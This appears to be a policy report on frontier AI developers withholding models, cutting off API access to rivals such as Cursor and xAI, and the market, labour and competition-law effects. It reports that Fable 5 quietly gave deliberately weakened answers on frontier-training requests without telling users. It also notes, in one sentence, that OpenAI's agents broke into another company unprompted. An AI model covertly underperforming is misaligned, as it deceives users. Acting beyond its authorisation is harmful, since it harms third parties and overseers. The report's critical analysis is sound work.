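| Benefit to users | 103.8 | 92.9 |

The merger doubles use in the first period because it removes the fee. In the second period, separate companies do better because the application firm switches to the rival's model. Published tools have cut the cost of adapting that model by 60%, while experience has cut the merged company's cost by a little under half. The merged company still makes 6% more than the two separate companies, but users are 11% worse off.

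With these values, merging is profitable for the two companies once k exceeds about 0.124. Users gain only above about 0.172, and society as a whole, counting the rival developer's lost profit, gains only above about 0.176. If k is between about 0.124 and 0.172, the companies would choose to merge and their users would be worse off. The exact figures mean little outside the example, since nobody has measured k for a real application. More generally, though, a merger can be profitable even when learning is well below the strength needed for users to benefit.

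Xu and colleagues also consider a merged company that can use the rival's model for some of its work. Users do better than under a strict tie whenever the company does so. A developer could offer the same choice of models that independent tools such as Cursor offer, but it would be sending business to a competitor.

The integration result covers only some of the effects of in-house operation. The economic model behind it has only one application, so the company shut out is the rival developer. It omits the products that outside firms would have built. It also treats the two developers' AI models as about equally capable. If a developer withholds an AI model that is far ahead, tying the application to it harms users little at first, because no rival's model could do the job. Users are harmed later, if rivals catch up and the application still runs only on its owner's model.

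## Access cut-offs and the alternatives open to outside firms

Developers have so far rarely refused to supply a company that only builds applications. Since 2025 Anthropic has cut off or reduced three companies' access to its Claude models, and OpenAI has given notice to a fourth. Two of the four trained frontier models themselves, and the other two belonged, or were about to belong, to a company that did.

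### Windsurf, OpenAI and xAI

Windsurf sold a coding tool that offered Claude. In early June 2025, when OpenAI was about to buy the company, Anthropic partly cut off Windsurf's access to the model. Brookings dates this to April, but that is when news of the planned purchase came out. Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* describes a significant reduction in Windsurf's direct access. Anthropic's chief science officer said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic was also trying to sell Claude Code, then a few months old, to the same programmers. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July, and another coding company, Cognition, bought Windsurf instead. Windsurf then regained access to Claude, which suggests that Anthropic had objected to the buyer more than to the product.

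In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had used it to test GPT-5 before launch. OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools to compare the two companies' models on coding, writing and safety. OpenAI still released GPT-5 that month.

In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI, the Elon Musk company that develops Grok, from using Claude. According to Brookings, xAI's staff had been reaching Claude through the coding tool Cursor and using it to help train and test their own model. Anthropic probably misses other cases like this, since its chief executive has admitted that the company is "not perfectly good" at keeping competitors from using its models internally.

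### OpenAI and Cursor

SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February 2026, later bought Cursor for $60 billion. OpenAI responded on 28 August with *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), giving notice that it would stop supplying Cursor. It withheld future models from Cursor from that date, starting with Astra, and proposed to end its access to existing models on 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed.

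The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) gives 12 November as the date access ends. OpenAI called it only a proposed date, and Michael Truell, a Cursor founder, said the two companies were discussing a solution, according to Euronext. The announcement therefore doesn't establish that access ended that day. The loss to Cursor's own menu of models had already begun in September, when OpenAI released Astra to the public.

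OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI under Musk's ownership, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also had only a limited time to cancel its contract with Cursor after a change of owner.

OpenAI had worked with Cursor for nearly four years and kept supplying it even after OpenAI began selling Codex, a competing product. It stopped because of Cursor's new owner. OpenAI either expected another breach or did not want to help Musk, who had sued it and lost earlier in the year. It would have sent the same letter in either case, so the letter does not show which motive it had.

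The damage to Cursor looks limited. Cursor said OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of its users' traffic. Programmers can also connect their own OpenAI accounts, although Popular AI (2026) warns in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* that several convenient features work only with models Cursor supplies.

Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would add computing power for Claude in Cursor. In January it had blocked xAI from using Claude through Cursor, and by August xAI and Cursor had the same owner. The market research firm IDC (2026) suggests that Anthropic's support may reflect the value of SpaceX's computers. If so, a developer will supply a rival that has something the developer needs.

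### Fable 5's limits on building rival models

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it limited how much the model would help anyone build another frontier model. The limits covered work such as building pipelines for a model's initial training, spreading training over many computers, and designing AI chips. Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to these requests without telling the user, whereas it visibly handed cybersecurity and biology requests to a weaker model.

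Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card but left it out of the launch announcement. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic might rewrite the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity or apply a little extra training. The company expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

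Anthropic gave safety as its reason, saying it did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems without similar safeguards. It added that its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and that a technical barrier would also stop people who ignored the terms.

Researchers objected within hours, including some who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopoly (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic was still using its top model for frontier research while trying to stop others from doing the same.

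Secrecy had a technical advantage. Many automated attacks on safeguards try thousands of prompts and learn from each refusal, and a silent limit gives them nothing to learn from. Anthropic gave another reason, quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because attackers can probe them, while invisible ones could be narrower and ready sooner. But hidden limits also prevent users from noticing and reporting mistakes. Safety researchers whose work resembles frontier development couldn't tell whether Fable 5 was giving them its best answer, and some hesitated to use it at all.

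Anthropic apologised on 10 June and said it would make the limits visible. Flagged requests now go to a Claude Opus model, and the user sees a notice. Through the API, Fable 5 instead refuses the request and gives a reason. The company warned that the change would flag more harmless requests. One user reported a downgrade while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper.

The change ended the secrecy, but the restriction is still in place. The stated reason only partly explains its scope. If Anthropic worried mainly about developers with poor safeguards, it could have exempted those with good ones. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, says the motive may be partly competitive and considers the restriction legitimate either way. That seems fair for the restriction itself, but it doesn't excuse selling customers a weakened answer as a full one.

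### What the contracts forbid

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of 23 November 2026, a customer may not "access the Services to build a competing product or service". The terms list training a competing AI model as an example after the word "including", but specify that this word does not limit what comes before it. Read literally, the ban therefore covers using Anthropic's services to build any coding tool that competes with Claude Code, and perhaps contract-review software that competes with the legal plug-in for Claude Cowork.

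The same terms let customers use Claude to power products they sell to others. Anthropic now has products for programmers, lawyers and accountants, so a very broad reading of the ban would remove most of that permission. Anthropic has kept supplying Cursor, so in practice it reads the ban more narrowly. But an outside firm must rely on Anthropic's restraint, and Anthropic may enter the firm's market after the firm has built its product.

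OpenAI's ban is narrower. The May 2025 version of its services agreement forbids customers to use the model's output to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". A start-up can therefore build a rival to Codex on OpenAI's API, but it can't use the API's output to train a rival coding model. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, found a similar ban in OpenAI's European terms in July 2026. Google's terms, as Brookings quotes them, also target competing models.

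For an application firm, the notice period probably matters more than the ban. Anthropic can end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, and can suspend a customer sooner if it reasonably believes the customer is building a competing product. Either way, it doesn't owe the customer lost profits, and its liability for most other losses is capped at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement gave OpenAI no general right to end the contract early without a breach or insolvency, but large customers such as Cursor negotiate their own terms. The Next Web notes that Europe's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who choose to switch, but not those whose provider cuts them off.

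### Safety, rivalry or security

The table adds the government's suspension of Fable 5, which hit every customer at once.

| Case | Stated ground | Competing product | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, June 2025 | Rivalry: OpenAI was about to own it | Claude Code | Claude returned under another owner |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Rivalry: it had used Claude to test GPT-5 | GPT-5 and Claude | GPT-5 launched anyway |
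| xAI, January 2026 | Rivalry: it had used Claude to develop its own model | Grok and Claude | xAI lost Claude |
| Fable 5's limits, June 2026 | Safety: faster AI development by others | Any rival frontier model | Visible within days, still in force |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended, June 2026 | National security | None | Fable 5 back on sale on 1 July |
| Cursor, August 2026 | Distrust: the owner's other companies had broken contracts | Codex; Grok and GPT | No new models; shut-off proposed for 12 November |

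No developer in these cases decided on its own to cut off an outside firm's access to a model because the model was too dangerous. The suspension of Fable 5 comes closest, but the government ordered it and Anthropic opposed it.

More often, outside firms have never had access to a dangerous capability. Most security companies never had Mythos Preview. Drug companies are in a similar position with Fable 5, because it passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5 therefore isn't yet usable for professional drug development. The company says it wants to close this gap through vetted access.

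The cases also make it harder for a start-up to sell itself. If a frontier developer buys it, the other developers may stop supplying it, so the start-up is worth less to the companies that might pay most. Investors who know this will pay less for its shares from the beginning.

### Switching and software that works with several models

A firm that loses access to one model can usually rent another. In March 2026 Brookings considered the latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google equally capable for coding. But those three companies had almost 90% of the business market at the end of 2025, and all three were moving into applications. If they all refused the same firm, it would have no close substitute among American closed models.

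Many companies have prepared for a cut-off. A chart in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) shows that the share of enterprises running at least three families of models rose from 68% to 81%. However, Messer is an entrepreneur arguing for this approach, and a company can run three models without being able to swap them in any one product.

To swap models easily, a firm has to own the harness around the model, as Nadella plans to do for the Microsoft product first built around Claude Cowork. The firm then keeps its instructions, customer records and tests in its own software. When a new model comes out, the firm runs the tests and sends each kind of job to the cheapest model that does it well enough. Messer compares firms that don't own their harness to companies that wrote decades of business logic in a database language that only Oracle supported, and later found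 that leaving Oracle meant rewriting all of it.

Customers who can switch also put some pressure on developers. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards interrupted them so often. He was commenting on Fable 5.1, which intervened in 85% fewer medical and biology questions than before. Anthropic had said in June that it would loosen the safeguards over time, so the complaints may only have sped up the change.

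None of this helps much against a withheld model. A harness can choose only among models that somebody sells or gives away.

### Open-weight models

A developer cannot cut a firm off from an open-weight model the firm has already downloaded. These models are also cheap. Brookings quotes Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, who estimated an 80% chance that a start-up seeking a16z funding was using a Chinese open model.

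Open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026) uses benchmark scores to estimate the lag. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind, which matters to a firm whose customers refuse Chinese models. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

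Both estimates compare models that the public can use, so they understate the distance to a model that a developer keeps for itself. If the withheld model is six months ahead of the best public one, the distances add up:

| Open-weight model | Behind the best public model | Behind the withheld model |
|---|---|---|
| Best overall | 3 months | 9 months |
| Best American | 6 months | 12 months |
| Best in cybersecurity | 6–7 months | 12–13 months |

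Six months is a reasonable assumption, though outsiders can't test a withheld model to check it. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend when Anthropic restricted it.

The sums also assume that withholding the best model does not affect the progress of open models. Open-model developers who rely mostly on their own research may stay about as far behind as they are now, but those who rely heavily on distillation, or training on the best model's answers, will fall further behind once they lose access to it.

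### Training a model of one's own

Cursor tried this. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* recounts that Claude Code overtook Cursor in annualised revenue in late 2025, and that Cursor declared a state of emergency and made training its own model a priority. In April 2026 it agreed a deal that gave it access to xAI's computers, with more than 700,000 AI chips coming online, and gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor. By July, Cursor was offering Grok 4.5, which it had released jointly with SpaceX. Cursor now had a model that no rival could take away, but it gave up its independence and then lost a supplier because SpaceX had bought it.

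A smaller firm can take an open-weight model and train it further on its own records. This costs far less than training a model from scratch and can work well for a narrow job, such as repairing one kind of software. The firm has to be careful about where its training data comes from, because Anthropic's terms give customers ownership of Claude's answers but forbid using Claude to train a competing model. A firm that asks Fable 5 for help training a frontier model from scratch will also run into limits.

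### A start-up six months behind

In an invented example, a coding start-up's customers each have 100 jobs a month, worth $10 apiece if an AI completes them. A developer keeps its best model to itself and sells an application that completes 85 of the jobs for $500. A customer who buys the application gains $350, so the start-up has to leave each of its customers at least that much.

The start-up can rent the best public model, which completes 70 jobs and costs $2 per attempt, or run an open-weight model, which completes 60 and costs 50 cents per attempt. If its tests catch every failure, it can also try every job on the open-weight model first and send the 40 failures to the public model.

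| What the start-up uses | Jobs completed | Cost of models | Highest price it can charge | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best public model | 70 | $200 | $350 | $150 |
| Open-weight model | 60 | $50 | $250 | $200 |
| Open-weight first, then public | 70 | $130 | $350 | $220 |

The start-up can survive because most of the jobs don't need the best model, and it does best by combining two weaker ones. But its survival depends on what the developer charges. If the developer cut its price from $500 to $300, the start-up would make $20 per customer using both models, break even using only the open model, and lose $50 using only the public one. Some customers will also need the 15 jobs that only the withheld model can do, and may take all their work to the developer to avoid paying for two tools. In six months the start-up may be able to rent a model as good as today's withheld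 one, but the developer will probably have a better one by then.

A security start-up is in a somewhat better position at first, because attackers can't use the withheld model either unless they steal it. If the start-up scans its customers' code with the best public model, it can find many of the flaws attackers could find with the same model. It can also run an open-weight model on the customer's machines, which suits a bank that won't show its code to a developer. People still have to confirm the flaws, repair them and make sure nothing else breaks, and the start-up can sell that work whichever model it uses.

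The disadvantage appears later. Suppose a model as strong as the withheld one goes on public sale after six months, and an open-weight equivalent follows six or seven months after that. By the time of the public release, the developer's customers will have had half a year to repair flaws that only a model this strong can find. The start-up can begin looking for them only when the public model arrives, the same day criminals start trying to get past its safeguards.

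## Effects on growth, work and the concentration of power

When a developer withholds its best model, a start-up may lose its business while its customers lose very little, because they can buy the developer's product instead. The loss to the whole economy depends on how many useful products the developer never builds. The developer's prices largely determine how the remaining gains are shared.

### One capability in ten industries

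Suppose a new AI capability is worth $10 billion a year in each of ten industries and costs $2 billion a year to run in each. If it is fully used in all ten, it adds $80 billion a year after costs.

If the developer sells API access, outside firms build applications for all ten industries. They compete with one another, so they earn little more than their costs. In each industry the developer makes $3 billion and customers gain $5 billion.

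If the developer withholds the model and runs the only application, customers have nobody else to buy from. The developer makes $5 billion in each industry it serves, and customers gain $3 billion. It couldn't make as much by selling API access, because buyers would send their easy work to a cheaper model.

| Arrangement (invented figures, $ billion a year) | Output after costs | Developer's profit | Customers' gain |
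|---|---|---|---|
| API access, ten industries | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| In-house, ten industries | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| In-house, eight industries | 64 | 40 | 24 |
| In-house, six industries | 48 | 30 | 18 |
| In-house, three industries | 24 | 15 | 9 |

A developer that can serve all ten industries itself does not reduce the economy's output, but it takes $20 billion from customers. One that can serve only three earns more by selling access, which is also better for everyone else. One that can serve seven, eight or nine earns more by keeping the model, but the economy then produces less.

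These figures leave out the danger. If API access also caused $40 billion a year in expected damage, and in-house operation prevented all of it, then serving six industries in-house would be better for society than selling access to all ten ($48 billion against $40 billion after subtracting the damage). With six industries, the restriction leaves society better off if it prevents more than $32 billion of damage a year.

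### How quickly uses spread

Even a developer that eventually serves every industry may take years to do so. Suppose there are ten industries, and using the AI adds $8 billion a year to the output of each. If the developer enters two industries a year, and outside firms with API access would have entered all ten in the first year, annual output is the same under both arrangements by year five. Over the five years, though, the gains total $400 billion with API access and $240 billion with in-house operation.

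Real outside firms are slower than that, and access alone doesn't make people use a technology. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, studied card payments by 174 million American consumers and found that only 2.9% paid for an AI service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI in April 2026. This figure leaves out free use and companies' own accounts, so it understates how many people use AI. But anyone with a card could have bought a subscription, so lack of access didn't stop the others.

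A dental practice with no programmers can't use an API until somebody builds a product on it. If the developer builds a good one, it may bring the capability to dentists sooner than a dozen start-ups would. The capability arrives later in trades that the developer ranks low, never thinks of or can't run itself.

### Who keeps the gains

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) distinguishes between AI that a company uses and AI that operates as a company itself. In the first case, the AI's owner collects a markup on one of the company's inputs. In the second, the owner takes over the whole output of the companies it displaces. The simulation covers only the first case, and the paper describes adding the second as the most consequential extension still to make.

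A hypothetical accounting practice takes in $100 million a year and pays $60 million of that in wages. If it pays a developer $10 million to use a model that does a third of the staff's work, the practice keeps its clients. If the developer instead sells bookkeeping directly to those clients for $70 million, the clients save $30 million and the practice closes. The developer still has to pay for computers and support, so its profit is much less than $70 million. But it now controls the price and may raise it once the practice has closed.

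Microsoft's Satya Nadella fears this outcome for the whole economy. In an essay that Stratechery quotes, he warned of companies in every sector "ceding value to a few models that eat everything they see". He compared it with the first phase of globalisation, when outsourcing hollowed out industrial regions while GDP looked fine. He thinks voters and governments would not tolerate a repeat. He proposes that each company build AI systems that learn from its own work and records, and stay able to replace the general model they run on.

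Nadella has a stake in this. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of a small number of AI systems* points out that Microsoft's own models lag behind the competition, and that the company is trying to keep businesses tied to its cloud and tools. In March 2025 he said that models were "getting commoditized", which is nearly the opposite worry. Thompson's objection was that globalisation did hollow out those regions, so Nadella's comparison may be a prediction rather than a warning.

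The remedy also works only if companies can rent the best model. If that model is available only inside the developer's application, a company has to give the developer its records or use a weaker model.

### Competition and falling prices

Plenty of evidence suggests that customers will do well anyway. Egan and colleagues conclude that consumers will probably keep a large share of the benefit of AI. They found that the large AI companies kept only 20% to 45% of their paying consumers for a year, fewer than many other subscription businesses keep, and that more people switched around major model releases. Customers were also very sensitive to price and increasingly treated the services as substitutes.

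The study makes one exception, for a developer whose quality is far above its rivals'. Withholding could produce that exception if one developer's products run on a model that nobody else can match. If several developers withhold equally good models and sell competing products, the study's conclusion should mostly hold. In the ten-industry example, two such developers competing in the same industry could push the price close to cost and leave customers with nearly all of the $8 billion. Customers in an industry that neither developer enters would gain nothing from this competition.

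The level of competition depends on how it is measured. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Measured by use, the frontier model market scored about 1,150 in July, roughly the same as a market split equally among nine companies.

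That figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, so its customers are probably more willing to switch than most. In the business market, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had almost 90%, so the index would be about 2,700 even if the three had equal shares. Neither figure includes withheld models. For a capability that only one developer has, the index is 10,000, however many companies sell ordinary chatbots.

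Korinek and Vipra (2024) acknowledged in *Concentrating Intelligence* that competition among developers was fierce, but they expected features of the technology to weaken it. Training costs were rising so fast that a market of any given size could support fewer and fewer developers, though the market was growing too. They also described a feedback loop in which the developer with the best internal model uses it to build the next one faster than its rivals. If the leader doesn't sell access to its best model, it keeps this advantage to itself.

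Customers may also gain because the developer's product is better. If the developer's knowledge of the model made each application in the example worth $12 billion instead of $10 billion, it would need to serve only eight industries to match the $80 billion from API access. Customers would still get less of the total unless another developer competed for them.

### Workers and existing firms

An AI model that can do an accountant's work threatens the accountant's job whether an employer rents the model or the developer runs it. But keeping the model in-house may protect some jobs for a while. If the developer serves only six of ten industries, workers in the other four carry on as before, and their customers still pay the old prices.

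The developer's choice has a larger effect on what displaced workers can do next. If it sells API access, three accountants who lose their jobs can open a firm that does the work of thirty. If it keeps the model to itself, they have to compete against that model with a weaker one. An established firm that rents AI also needs employees who know its clients, and can share some of the gain with those employees. A developer serving the same clients from its headquarters needs fewer such employees.

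Anthropic has published its own scenarios for the American economy in 2030. Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that AI raises output in all three, and that faster automation could leave knowledge workers with flat wages or no job. Huxiu's *当AI让GDP暴涨32%，劳动者却可能更穷* (2026) gives the figures for the most extreme one:

| Extreme scenario for 2030 | Figure |
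|---|---|
| US output, compared with no AI | 32.4% higher |
| Unemployment, all workers | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 17.9% |
| Knowledge workers' wages, compared with no AI | 11.5% lower |
| Labour's share of income | 45.2%, down from 60% |

Workers as a group would earn about as much as they would have without AI, while income from capital would rise by 81%. Huxiu stresses that this is a scenario and not a forecast. The figures don't separate developers from other owners of capital. If firms across the economy rent AI to cut their wage bills, their shareholders would get much of the increase, but more of it would go to developers' shareholders if developers run the applications themselves.

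Dwarkesh Patel estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the number of AI workers a leading developer can run is growing tenfold a year, because the developer keeps buying computers and a model of a given ability needs less computing over time. On that trend, OpenAI would go from about 10 million AI workers this year to a billion two years later. He finds it very plausible that by 2030 a single company will have the labour of more workers than there are people on Earth.

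He admits that these workers can't yet do whole jobs, and that a billion of them are worth far less than the number suggests if each needs checking. In a December essay, Patel adds that the data don't yet show AI automating any white-collar job from start to finish. But if the trend holds, it matters a great deal who directs these workers. A developer that runs everything in-house decides alone what they do, whereas selling access leaves those decisions to thousands of outside firms.

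### What the US figures can't show

In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, according to the revised figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is close to the average of 2.2% a year since 1947. Workers' pay and benefits made up 52.7% of output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. (Anthropic's 60% starting point must use a different measure, so the two aren't comparable.)

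Labour's share was falling long before any developer withheld a model, though AI may account for part of the second figure. Akimitsu cites research that ties the decline to the growth of a few highly profitable firms in most industries since the early 1980s.

The effect of withholding a model would be even harder to detect. Most AI use that quarter ran on models that anyone could rent, and no statistics exist for an economy in which Anthropic sold Mythos Preview to everybody in April. The effect may also be small compared with the errors in the productivity estimates. In the example, a developer serving six industries costs the economy $32 billion a year, or about 0.1% of roughly $30 trillion. The revision alone changed the estimate of annual productivity growth by three times as much, from the 2.1% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4%.

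A better test would look at individual industries. When a developer starts selling a model it had withheld, economists could check whether new firms enter and prices fall in the industries the developer had not been serving. If so, keeping the model in-house had probably held those industries back.

### Who can defend themselves

A withheld hacking model gives its developer both a tool for finding flaws and early knowledge of what attackers will soon be able to do. Others can benefit from these too, but not equally.

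Suppose such a model could find ten serious flaws in each hospital's systems, seven in widely used programs and three in software the hospital wrote itself. If the developer scans the widely used programs and reports the flaws, every hospital that installs the updates gets rid of those seven. Only hospitals that can use the model, or buy a scan from the developer, get rid of the other three. The rest keep them at least until a comparable model goes on sale.

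Old equipment is at greater risk. If a manufacturer no longer supports a scanner or a water pump, nobody will write a patch even if the developer reports the flaw.

In-house operation could give fairer access than Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, which it shared with a few dozen partners through Glasswing. A scanning service could be open to any hospital that proves it owns the code to be scanned. The developer would still choose which programming languages and kinds of machine to support, and it would have little commercial reason to start with the poorest customers. Their security also affects others, because an intruder who gets into a small supplier can often use its connections to reach a larger customer. The supplier will pay only for its own protection, so if the developer charges a commercial price, too few suppliers will buy.

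Developers can share warnings more easily than tools. A developer could tell every bank that attackers will probably soon be able to chain minor flaws into serious attacks, and the banks could separate their networks without access to the model. Similarly, vaccine makers and companies that screen DNA orders need to know what a withheld model can design. But a warning detailed enough to be useful to defenders may also help an attacker.

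### Power over rivals and governments

Dylan Patel thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August, he said that each began 2026 with about two gigawatts or less and would end it with more than five. He expects the two companies to take 40–50% of new capacity in 2027. To reach a combined 100 gigawatts by the end of 2028, they would need 70–80% of the capacity added that year. He calls that goal very aggressive.

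His figures give the two companies roughly 80–90 gigawatts out of more than 200 worldwide, which is less than half. His claim of "most" therefore depends on their machines being newer, since he estimates that the latest chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. It also depends on the two companies paying more for capacity. He thinks they would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt a year to get that much, up from $10–15 million now. Everyone else's costs would then rise, including those of outside firms that had fallen back on open-weight models.

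If the two companies withheld their best models, they would be less able to pay such prices. A developer therefore can't easily keep buying most of the world's computers after it stops selling its models, unless its own applications earn enough or investors fund the research.

Korinek and Vipra warn that concentration in the AI market could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power. One route is buying political influence. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a company the means and the motive to do this, and that the influence then protects its market power. Zuckerman, in *AI's railroad to corruption*, sees a risk of returning to the tainted democracy of America's Gilded Age. This danger exists even if developers sell everything they make.

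Exclusive access gives a company power that money alone doesn't. A company with the only model able to break into well-protected systems has an ability that states normally reserve for their intelligence agencies. It could learn more about the weaknesses of a rival or a ministry than that organization knows itself. No evidence suggests that Anthropic or OpenAI has deliberately used a model this way, though OpenAI's agents did break into another company without being told to.

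A government may also come to depend on the developer's judgement. Earlier in 2026 the US Department of War wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on tighter limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Thompson connects that dispute with the hidden limits in Fable 5, which he thinks showed that Anthropic could and would silently alter its models to get the policies it prefers. If officials had to request results from the developer's staff instead of using the model themselves, the company could refuse individual requests. That might stop an abusive government, but it would also give unelected people a veto.

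For now, states have more power than developers when they choose to use it. The American government got Fable 5 off the market within a day. Developers also rely on suppliers they can't replace. By Akimitsu's count, the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits. This dependence limits what any developer can do alone, at least until it can make its own chips or its government takes its side.

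Neither Dwarkesh nor Dylan Patel could describe a convincing future in which power stays spread out. Power tends to concentrate because training costs the same however many people use the model, a better model earns more from scarce computing power, and each model helps to build the next. Handing control to the government would only concentrate power there instead, and Dylan Patel said he didn't trust the government or the heads of the two companies.

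### Countries without a frontier developer

Few countries have a company that could withhold a frontier model. When Akimitsu groups developers by nationality, the concentration index for new frontier models rises from about 2,980 in 2023 to 5,540 in 2026, although the 2026 figure covers only 23 models. The United States and China account for nearly all of them.

With API access, a Brazilian firm can build a billing application for Brazilian hospitals. It pays an American developer for the model, but the programmers' wages, the firm's profit and the tax on both stay in Brazil. If the developer runs the application itself, Brazil imports a finished service and may wait a long time for a version that handles its tax code. Brazilians may not gain much from owning shares in local companies that use AI. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, competition removes those companies' extra profits,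 and the lasting surplus goes to the foreign owner of the technology.

Dependence also exposes a country to cut-offs. Akimitsu argues that the main threat from a concentrated input is losing it altogether, because a higher price barely changes the cost of the final product. In 2024, for example, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, a metal used in some chips. The American directive of June 2026 had a similar effect on foreign users of Fable 5. A Brazilian firm that had built its application on an API could have moved it to another model, with some loss of quality, but hospitals that had bought a finished American application would have had no application of their own to move.

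Many users have already turned to Chinese open-weight models, which accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July, compared with 33% for American developers' models. Each restriction on American models gives foreign firms another reason to build on Chinese ones, even if those are weaker.

That works for billing but poorly for defence, where a country needs tools about as good as its attackers'. When the US government eased the June restrictions, American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5.

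## Rules that could keep the protection and limit the exclusion

An outside firm that wants a model its developer won't sell has little chance of getting it through an American court. US competition law lets even a monopolist choose its customers in most circumstances, and courts are most lenient towards a company that has never sold the product its rivals want. European law goes somewhat further in requiring companies to supply rivals. Several people have proposed new rules, mostly for developers that already sell access, so a developer might escape some of them by selling only finished products.

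### What competition law already requires

The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), known as *Trinko*. A 1996 federal law required Verizon, the main local telephone company in New York, to let competitors use parts of its network. In late 1999 competitors complained that Verizon was not filling their orders, and regulators made it pay the competitors $10 million and the US Treasury $3 million. A law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T, one of those competitors, then sued Verizon for monopolisation and lost.

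The Court held that it is legal to have a monopoly and charge monopoly prices, partly because the hope of doing so encourages companies to take risks and innovate. It was wary of forcing companies to share, since this can discourage both the owner and its rivals from investing. Judges would also have to set prices and terms, a job they are poorly suited to. And rivals who must negotiate with each other may collude.

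The main exception comes from a 1985 case about skiing in Aspen. A company that owned three of the four ski areas stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, and refused to sell that owner tickets to its three areas even at full retail price. Turning down that money suggested that the company hoped to gain more later by weakening its rival. Verizon, by contrast, had never chosen to deal with its competitors, and it didn't sell the disputed services to the public. The Court said that even the Aspen case was at or near the limit of what the law can punish.

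Under these precedents, a developer's past sales matter a lot. If Anthropic closed its API to coding companies that had paid for it for years, those companies could compare themselves to the fourth ski area, though they would still have to prove that Anthropic had monopoly power. A company that wanted Anthropic's Model 2 would have almost no case, because Anthropic never sold it. Selling a model to some customers is also legally riskier than selling it to none. The Court distinguished Verizon from an electricity company that had carried power for some customers and refused others. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer not to start selling a model it may later want to keep for itself.

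*Trinko* leaves outside firms two arguments for access. First, the case concerned one company acting alone, and the Court noted that joint action by competitors raises greater concerns. Several developers that agreed to withhold their best models, even for safety, would be easier to challenge than one that decided by itself. Second, the Court relied on the fact that telephone regulators were already policing Verizon. No regulator yet does this for AI models, so the case for antitrust suits is stronger. But a judge who ordered access would have to keep deciding whether each new version, usage limit or safety filter complied with the order, and the Court thought judges unsuited to such work.

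Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted in September, include firms that use a product as an input among the consumers the law protects. Truth on the Market's *Competing Too Well* (2026) describes three stages of an investigation. The authority asks whether the company is dominant, then whether its conduct distorts competition, and the company can then try to justify that conduct as necessary or efficient. At this last stage, a developer could argue, with supporting evidence, that it keeps its model in-house for safety.

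The EU's Court of Justice has been more willing than the American court to require access. In 2025 it ruled on Google's refusal to make an Italian app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto. It held that when a dominant company has built a platform for outsiders, refusing one of them access can be an abuse even if that outsider could manage without it. The outsider has to show that access is indispensable only if the company built the platform solely for its own use. Either way, the owner may refuse access that would endanger the platform's security. An API is a platform for outsiders, while a model that has only ever run inside its developer's products looks more like something built for the company's own use. European law is therefore also more lenient towards a developer that never opens its model.

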